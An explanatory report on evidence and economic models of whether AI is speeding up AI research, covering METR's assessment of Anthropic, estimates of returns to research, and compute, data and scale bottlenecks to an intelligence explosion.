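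If AI speeds up research, a company's models should improve faster. METR looked for this at Anthropic, with more access to internal data than any earlier outside group had described, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees to the project, which ran from 12 August to 29 October and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff.

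Anthropic showed METR data on its stages of training, the compute it used for each, its staffing and AI use, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, the Associated Press reports (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). It does accept free use of their models, and it used Anthropic's models mostly to analyse data.

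The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how quickly scores have risen since October 2025 with their rate of increase between March 2024 and October 2025. The result depends on which models and methods are used.

| What METR compared | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the pace from March 2024 to October 2025 |
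|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks at Anthropic | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it would previously have made in two. But this multiple is meaningful only if ten points near the top of the index represent about as much progress as ten points lower down, which is hard to check.

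Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card (a document that accompanies a model), according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule out a reading that the public models alone would allow, in which progress was steady except for a single jump with the Mythos model.

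METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, in which case its progress has sped up less than it appears. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Without more evidence, the figure of 1.4 is a reason to treat the estimate of 1.9 with caution.

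METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier one, which is also the figure Lifland and colleagues give.

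Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, the company said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redacted material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version.

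The redacted evidence may not make the case stronger. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. The public must therefore trust METR's judgement on whether AI caused the acceleration, which is the point that matters most for the argument. One reason to give that judgement some weight is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

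### What a doubling implies about researchers

Doubling the pace of overall progress would require a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra assumes that capability depends on software improvements multiplied by training compute. If each had contributed half of the earlier growth, and training compute kept growing as before, software progress would have to be three times as fast for the overall pace to double. If software had contributed two thirds, it would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times, and widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

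Software progress in turn needs experiments as well as researchers. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two matter equally:

pace of software progress ∝ √(research labour × experimental compute)

With the same experimental compute, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, researchers would need about ten times as much effective labour. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times from internal models.

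Cotra compares this to researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would do less, because large teams duplicate work and spend time coordinating.

This agreement between the model and the staff should not carry much weight, because the calculation squares the speedup in software progress, which magnifies small changes in the starting estimate. If overall progress had been 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, the same calculation, with equal shares for software and compute, would require software progress to be 1.8 times as fast and labour to increase only about threefold, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. People may also overestimate how much AI helps them. Even a tenfold gain may not be enough to keep progress accelerating, and a tentative calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the feedback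 was not yet strong enough.

### Clear answers and research judgement

METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, which have clear criteria for success. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives a reason to think that progress on other tasks may lag behind. By April 2026, progress had sped up on three of the four measures Epoch AI examined: the ECI, METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. All three draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where companies can train models on vast numbers of tasks because a computer can check the answers.

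The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, allowed models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before the other measures sped up, so the analysis could have missed a change. Epoch AI linked the acceleration on the other three measures to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models arrived in 2024 and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. People can therefore speed up AI progress by finding a better method, and a faster trend alone does not show that AI is doing more of the research.

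Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks make AI look far more capable than it is at real work. Naam estimated from index scores that the best models in September 2026 should complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own internal work, which is about 12 minutes. Google's is about 9 minutes. The gaps shrank to 33 and 41 times when Naam compared similar models.

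The short times partly reflect the high bar of 80%. OpenAI's agents finished almost half of the tasks lasting two to four hours without help, so they can do work much longer than 12 minutes about half the time. Real assignments also fail for reasons that have little to do with length, such as a vague request, missing data or an impossible task. If more than a fifth of short tasks fail for such reasons, no system will reach 80% at any length. Naam considers this objection, and also the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic has not published comparable data, which Naam calls irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. Better benchmarks may not settle the dispute soon, because METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) now find these abilities harder to measure, as they indicate in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant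 model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

Research judgement also involves several skills, and AI is better at some than others. One is choosing the next experiment on a defined problem, where the result arrives within hours or days. AI already judges such next steps better than people in some situations. Much AI research takes this form because it happens on computers and has many clear measures of success. A company could make a lot of progress with systems that do only this.

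Researchers who choose a problem to work on for a year find out late whether they chose well. They have few past examples to guide them, and the programme can fail for reasons unrelated to the choice. OpenAI's researchers delegate very little of this planning to AI. That could be because AI is bad at it, but researchers may also prefer to keep the most interesting part of the job, and managers may not want to give up control of what the company builds.

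Forecasters who think full automation is near assume that these skills will follow the others fairly quickly. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations that AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues all expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extended Anthropic's internal trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Owen and Bye watched models fail at a complete project and judged AI to be far from automating AI research, though they called its progress exceptionally fast.

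The trends behind the forecasts come largely from coding and other work that is easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if AI still lacked a researcher's sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, a shortage of human labour could hold back software progress. Companies could keep adding AI workers, but each addition would help less because the same few people would still have to decide what they should all work on.

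## When AI building AI speeds up and when it fades

Cunningham and colleagues point out that machines able to design better machines might not cause an intelligence explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. I. J. Good had thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But an AI workforce could double its own abilities and then slow down because the next doubling takes four times as much work. The third premise, that progress feeds on itself, would then be false.

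Research usually gets harder over time. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found in a 2020 paper that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more researchers to keep progressing at the same rate. AI has used up some of its easy gains too. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. A company can make each fix only once.

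### Three versions of the loop

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy model to explain the two outcomes. A company has a fixed stock of chips, enough to run one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers contain enough ideas to double the AI's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Whether progress then speeds up or fades depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

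| Papers needed for the first three doublings | Time each doubling takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3 and 4.5 months | Progress fades |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2 and 2 months | Progress continues at a steady rate |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months | Progress speeds up |

Ideas get harder to find in all three cases. But the workforce doubles each time, so progress still speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

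### The growth equation

Economists describe this contest with an equation that goes back to Charles Jones's 1995 work on economic growth. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is software quality, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers, human or AI, adjusted for how good they are.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

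The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress always fades. AI companies have avoided this by hiring. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading companies grew two- to threefold each year from 2023 to 2025.

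Full automation provides another source of labour. When AI does all the research, better software means more or better researchers on the same chips. The simplest assumption is that labour grows in proportion to software quality, so that E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the growth rate gives:

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress speeds up. If λ is smaller, progress fades. Dividing by β turns this into a condition on a single number, the returns to research effort:

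r = λ ÷ β > 1

Software quality doubles r times whenever the total research effort to date doubles. In the toy model, where λ is 1, r is about 0.6 in the case that fades and 1.7 in the case that speeds up.

Papers define r differently. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β. His r and the one used here pass 1 at the same point, but otherwise they differ unless β is 1. The toy explosion has an r of 1.7 by the definition used here and 1.4 by Ord's.

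The assumption that E = kA is safest when A measures inference efficiency, because halving the cost of running an AI lets a company run twice as many copies. When A measures training efficiency, better software produces a more capable system instead of more copies, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that effective labour may not grow in proportion to A. If labour grew only with the square root of A, λ would have to be more than twice β for progress to speed up.

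Ord notes that the version based on efficiency describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers keeps growing but they get no smarter. Ord treats this as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

The equation also implies that a faster pace alone does not show that r is above 1, because any large, one-off addition to research labour speeds up progress for a while, even if the loop later fades. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is compatible with r being above or below 1.

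### A worked example

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which gives an r of about 1.4. These values are averages of estimates for three fields of AI in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They assume the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, about as long as recent software improvements have taken to double training efficiency.

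The exponents differ by 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. The table compares this with a case where λ is 0.7 and β is 1.0, so each doubling takes about 23% longer than the last (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23).

| Doubling of software quality | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.7, β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
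| Second | 3.4 months | 5.5 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 6.8 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 24 months |
| All nine together | 17 months | 9 years |

After nine doublings, software is 512 times as good as at the start. In the accelerating case, these doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast, so a year's worth of progress at the original pace would take about five weeks.

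The same arithmetic gives an impossible result if the doublings never stop. An endless series would take 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.76) months, or about 19 months. Infinitely many doublings would have to fit into the two months after the ninth, and the twentieth would take less than a day.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to reach infinity. A formula can fit the start of a process well and stop fitting later, as an exponential formula does for a population that runs short of food. Chan and colleagues note that some problems must be solved in sequence and that hardware can only run so fast. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell adds that there are limits to how well millions of AI researchers could divide up their work. Economists have checked such equations only against growth of a few percent a year, so nobody knows how well they describe growth a hundred times faster.

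Progress can also speed up forever without reaching infinity at any particular date. Ord gives the example dA/dt = A × log(A), where A eventually outgrows every exponential but is finite at every moment. The jump to infinity comes from the particular equation economists chose. The interval could be short even without this jump, since an improvement of a few hundredfold might be enough to take AI from human level to far beyond it.

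### What r does not settle

The 17-month estimate depends heavily on numbers nobody knows well. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which implies that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic. They say there is too little data to estimate each exponent separately, but they hope their ratio is more reliable.

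The ratio determines whether progress speeds up, but how quickly it speeds up depends on the difference between the exponents. If λ and β were both half as large, r would still be about 1.4, but the difference would shrink from 0.39 to 0.195. Each doubling would then take 87% as long as the one before, instead of 76%, and reaching a tenfold pace would take about 32 months instead of 17.

Software can still improve quickly for a while when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider an r of 0.7 with no duplicated work, so λ is 1 and β is about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last. (The increase is larger than in the table, where r is also 0.7, because the exponents are further apart.) They suppose that millions of AI researchers have already cut the first doubling to one month. Five doublings would then take about 300 days and make software roughly 30 times as good.

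Eth and Davidson think this may be similar to a year of today's progress from all sources, including more chips. But it would start from AI that can already do all AI research, so even a loop that fades could carry AI some way beyond human level before slowing down.

### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Ho and Whitfill did this for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured effort by counting published papers in each field, and took the rate of software improvement from existing studies. The central estimates for all three fields are above 1, but the 90% intervals for two of the fields extend below 1.

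Eth and Davidson started with similar estimates for five kinds of software, ranging from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, and a rougher figure of about 4 for algorithms in general. They adjusted upwards for improvements the estimates leave out, such as better training after the main run, and arrived at a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because a company that could not add chips might find new algorithms more slowly.

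| Estimate of r | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson, with growing hardware | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Eth and Davidson, with fixed hardware | none given | 0.5 to 2 |
| Tadepalli, inference efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

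(Tadepalli's range is a 95% interval, and Eth and Davidson's ranges are judgements.)

Counting papers is a crude way to measure effort because it misses ideas from neighbouring fields, such as the "residual connections" in language models, which were inspired by work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method based on OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Each year the company's staff grew about 2.3-fold and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while language models' training efficiency tripled. Giving compute two thirds of the weight, as they do, puts r at about 0.96, just below the threshold, so changing how effort is measured is enough to change the predicted result from an explosion to a slow fade.

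Several things could make the published estimates too high. Companies were rapidly adding compute in the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from additional chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains at high levels of compute but fairly small gains at low levels. Researchers may also have picked the easiest ideas at each new scale, which they couldn't keep doing if the scale stopped growing.

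On the other side, most estimates cover only the main training run and leave out later training and better tools. Ho and Whitfill add that OpenAI draws on academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Counting academic work would lower the estimated growth in research effort and so raise the estimate of r. A simple count of AI researchers might also understate how much smarter ones contribute.

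The largest adjustment is for experimental compute. Ho and Whitfill calculate that r might fall by two thirds if a company's experimental compute stayed fixed, which would put all their estimates below 1. But Whitfill and Wu (2025) got opposite answers from two versions of their model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

Whatever r is now, it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect those limits to be just above human-level AI. They think training the first human-level AI will probably take far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests there is plenty of room for improvement.

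### More researchers or more tasks

A single measure of software quality doesn't distinguish between doing a task with less compute and doing a task that AI could not do before. Tadepalli separates these into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute produces on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

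Efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly for progress to keep speeding up on fixed hardware. If only efficiency improves, a company gets a vast AI workforce, but its progress is limited by how fast people finish the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same AI workforce is spread over more tasks. Tadepalli therefore calculates an r for each, and both must be above 1.

Tadepalli combines three training-based estimates of efficiency growth with a fourth, based on how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a science test has fallen. Together, they imply that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff grows almost as fast, about 2.4-fold, so r is only 1.07.

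Tadepalli estimates r for capability from METR's time horizons and the lengths of the 96 tasks METR uses to measure them. If research tasks have a similar spread of lengths, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still have to do. Three doublings would reduce a human share of 50% to about 3%. After excluding the part of the trend in time horizons that comes from additional compute, Tadepalli estimates r at 3.45.

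To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for each input. Both conditions held in 49% of them. This is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the published evidence and left out limits on experimental and training compute. The simulations are more useful for identifying which measurement matters most. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

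The apparently comfortable figure for capability depends on Tadepalli's strong assumption that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Some short tasks may be hard for AI because they require judgement. If AI remained unable to do some of them, the human share would stop shrinking and capability could become the weaker condition after all.

Tadepalli's model also relaxes the second premise. AI never quite takes over all research in this model, but progress can keep speeding up as long as the part that needs people shrinks fast enough.

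### How much each new model has to help

Cunningham and colleagues ask a question that companies could answer from their own records: how much more research does a slightly better model allow? Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research from a more capable AI × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the last quantity they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a one-point gain requires algorithms about 15% better (1 ÷ 6.5 in their calculation). With a return of 1, those algorithms require about 15% more research. A one-point gain therefore provides enough extra research for the next one only if it raises research productivity by at least 15%.

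Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. For Anthropic's progress to be self-reinforcing, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make the company's research at least 15% more productive.

The current figure is probably lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Over 16 points, that is a compounded gain of about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

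Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is an overestimate, and it covers only the work that people do. Research also needs experiments, so quadrupling staff output would increase research output by less than a factor of four. In the simple model Cotra uses, where labour and experimental compute matter equally, research output would only double, which comes to about 4% per point.

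Another set of figures in the same paper suggests that the loop is still too weak. In these figures, the gain in research per point equals the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. That share would have to be at least half for the gain to reach 15%. No company publishes the share. It has probably been low, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

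The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may have added more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loop is probably still below the threshold but is getting stronger, and could pass it in the near future. Their threshold depends on the same uncertain return to research as the other estimates, and a return of 1.5 instead of 1 would lower it to about 10%.

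### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even a loop that passed the threshold might improve only some of AI's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research. AI could keep getting better at improving algorithms while its skill at managing a hospital or negotiating a contract rose slowly, perhaps because it has little data on those jobs to learn from.

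Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. They expect it to extend beyond AI research to other work that computers can check quickly, such as mathematics and much of software development. The resulting AI would not be superhuman as defined here, which requires outperforming experts in most intellectual fields, but it could still be dangerous. An AI can also quickly find out whether an attempt to break into a computer system succeeded, so superhuman hacking might be among the first results.

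The loop could also stall because AI improves only some of the algorithms it depends on. Suppose building a model involves two processes, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would cut the total compute from 100 units to 55. Even if that process needed no compute, the total would still be 50 units, so overall efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call a burst of progress that stalls in this way a "growth spurt". To outside observers, its early months could look just like the start of an intelligence explosion.

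Progress seems most likely to speed up where testing an idea takes little compute, as when engineers try to make a trained model run faster. Testing a new design for the model itself takes much more. But some of the improvements that are easy to test can yield only limited gains. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI research can make it at most twice as fast.

However, an acceleration that begins in one narrow area might spread to others. An AI that was good only at improving algorithms could discover a method for learning new skills from very few examples, or for continuing to learn while in use. Either method would help with the kinds of work where a lack of data had held AI back.

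## What could slow fully automated AI research

The calculations with r count only labour as an input to research. A real company also needs chips for experiments, data to train its models and time for training runs to finish, and some steps may still have to wait for a person. Any of these bottlenecks could slow progress, however many AI researchers the company had. According to the fourth premise, they would do so too late to keep AI below the level at which the risk becomes severe. It therefore matters how much progress AI could make before each bottleneck slowed it.

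### Compute for experiments

Researchers test an idea by training a model with it, which takes chips. Suppose a company has 10 researchers and enough chips for 10 experiments a week. If each idea needs one researcher and one experiment, hiring 90 more researchers won't produce more results, because they would have no chips to use. Economists call inputs like these complements. Researchers and compute would be substitutes if the new researchers could get results without more chips, for instance by studying old experiments closely enough to skip most of the bad ideas.

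Most real cases lie between these extremes. Tom Davidson explores them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a formula that economists apply to labour and machinery:

pace of software progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Compute, labour and pace all start at 1. If ρ (rho) is negative and compute stays fixed, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the pace can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ). For a ρ of −0.2, this ceiling is 2^5, or 32 times the starting pace. Economists often convert ρ into an "elasticity of substitution", 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), which is below 1 when inputs are complements and above 1 when they are substitutes. The table shows how much faster progress becomes when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

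| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | about 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | about 320,000 | none |

Evidence from other industries suggests a low ceiling on the pace of AI software progress. Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing to argue that a software-driven explosion would soon die out. Davidson's reconstruction of this argument implies that AI software could progress at most about six times as fast as it does now, even with unlimited AI researchers. Other economic estimates imply ceilings between 2 and 100 times the present pace.

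Progress could still come in a burst even if its pace has a ceiling. Suppose AI researchers were so plentiful that the pace reached its ceiling at once, and that each doubling of software quality then took twice as long as the last because ideas got harder to find. If the first doubling would otherwise take 4.5 months, a ceiling of 32 times the normal pace would cut it to about four days. After nine months, software would be about 64 times as good, compared with four times as good if it had doubled every 4.5 months. With a ceiling of six, it would be about 13 times as good, and with a ceiling of two, only five times. The size of the burst therefore depends heavily on the exact elasticity.

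Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor at AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, wages and the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute and companies respond by more than doubling their compute per employee, the elasticity is above 1. Their first estimate was 2.58, which would mean that limited compute puts no ceiling on research progress.

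Their second version counts large experiments instead of raw compute. Researchers may learn little about a huge model by testing a tiny one, so they may need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, which keep growing. The estimated elasticity in this version was −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

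The two versions give opposite answers because experiments became cheaper in one and more expensive in the other. Suppose the price of compute halves while the largest training run grows tenfold. A fixed amount of compute now costs half as much, but an experiment 1% the size of the largest run costs five times as much. Over the period studied, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute was getting cheaper, they were choosing to use it in place of staff, but if large experiments were getting more expensive, they were spending more because they could not do without those experiments.

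Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result, and doing so changed it completely. The first version's estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowered it to 0.89, just inside the range for complements. Both versions assume that research compute was always one third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. If that ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong.

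The second version would limit progress at an automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues point out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs by the same proportion. The laboratory therefore could not run any more experiments relative to the size of its largest runs. Progress would then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

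Davidson replies that the historical evidence counts against a bottleneck in near-frontier experiments. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of these experiments that anyone could run fell substantially. If they were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but he sees no sign that it did.

He also doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. The estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automated research could multiply labour by thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their company's best. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but they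 do address the effect of ability. Smarter researchers could stop failing experiments early, design better ones, or switch to methods that need fewer experiments.

Davidson thinks the ceiling is most likely above 30, but the Forethought note gives only a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year. That is a far larger jump than the fourth premise requires.

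### Gains that appear only at large scale

Davidson's argument from history assumes that algorithms kept improving independently of the growth in training runs. A closely related question is whether the most important improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Josephson calls this a crux of the debate in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post for Epoch AI.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of those gains by training small models with and without well-known improvements and measuring how much compute each one saved. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying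 their separate gains. Adding published estimates for improvements they could not test still left the total below 100.

Scale seems to explain most of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design for language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extrapolated this trend to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023 and got a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data, which also depends on scale, contributed a factor of 3.7. Everything else they counted contributed only a factor of 2.6. These factors multiply to roughly 3,400, and the two that depend on scale account for 88% of the gain in logarithmic terms.

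If this is right, a company can appear to make steady algorithmic progress just by buying chips. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same efficiency technique. The series shows progress of about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but none when measured against ordinary transformers, because the technique gives the same twofold gain at every size.

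A company with a fixed stock of chips might make less progress than the historical trend suggests. It might also overlook good ideas, because an improvement that matters at large scale can look unimpressive in a small test. This weakens Davidson's suggestion that automated researchers could rely on smaller experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula:

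capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 100 changes nothing while T stays at 10. If the company then doubles T to 20, capability rises to 400, because there is now enough compute to benefit from the better algorithms.

They also offer a less discouraging explanation of the evidence. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so researchers may have looked for algorithms that would suit larger training runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for different algorithms, though nobody knows how much improvement they would find. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adds that when progress depends on scale, a larger fixed compute budget may allow larger gains, and the leading companies already have very large budgets.

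The findings of Gundlach and colleagues rest on a long extrapolation, since their largest transformers had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Better settings might also have helped the LSTMs. The experiments cover only improvements up to 2023, before reasoning models arrived. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for a similar dependence on scale in data from published models and found it negligible.

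Anthropic stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability. This counts against the idea that better algorithms help only when training runs grow equally fast. It is weaker evidence about whether algorithmic progress depends on running more or larger experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so companies could also run more or larger experiments while they made those gains. A fair test would need a company whose total compute had stopped growing, and no leading company has been in that position.

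### Data and feedback

A shortage of training data could also slow AI research. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the internet will have too little new data for AI to keep improving even at today's pace. Experts can write example answers for an AI system to imitate, but they may struggle to do so once the system is better than they are.

In coding and mathematics, companies get around this by having the model make many attempts at a problem, checking them by computer, and training the model on the ones that succeed. If checking a program takes 10 seconds, one machine can check more than 3 million attempts a year. A biologist who changes a gene in a cell may have to wait a week to see the effect, which allows about 52 rounds a year. The biologist can run many tests at once, but each one needs materials, equipment and a person or machine to handle the samples.

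Biological results are also noisier than those of a proof checker, which gives the same result every time it checks the same proof. A test of a good idea might fail because the sample was contaminated. Repeating the test helps, but halving the random error takes four times as many repeats.

AI research is closer to coding than to biology. An AI agent can change a training method, run it and see whether the resulting model scores better, although large experiments take much longer than 10 seconds. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Some of those gains, such as those from filtering bad text out of a training set, may come only once, but AI may be able to keep making others, for example by building new practice environments.

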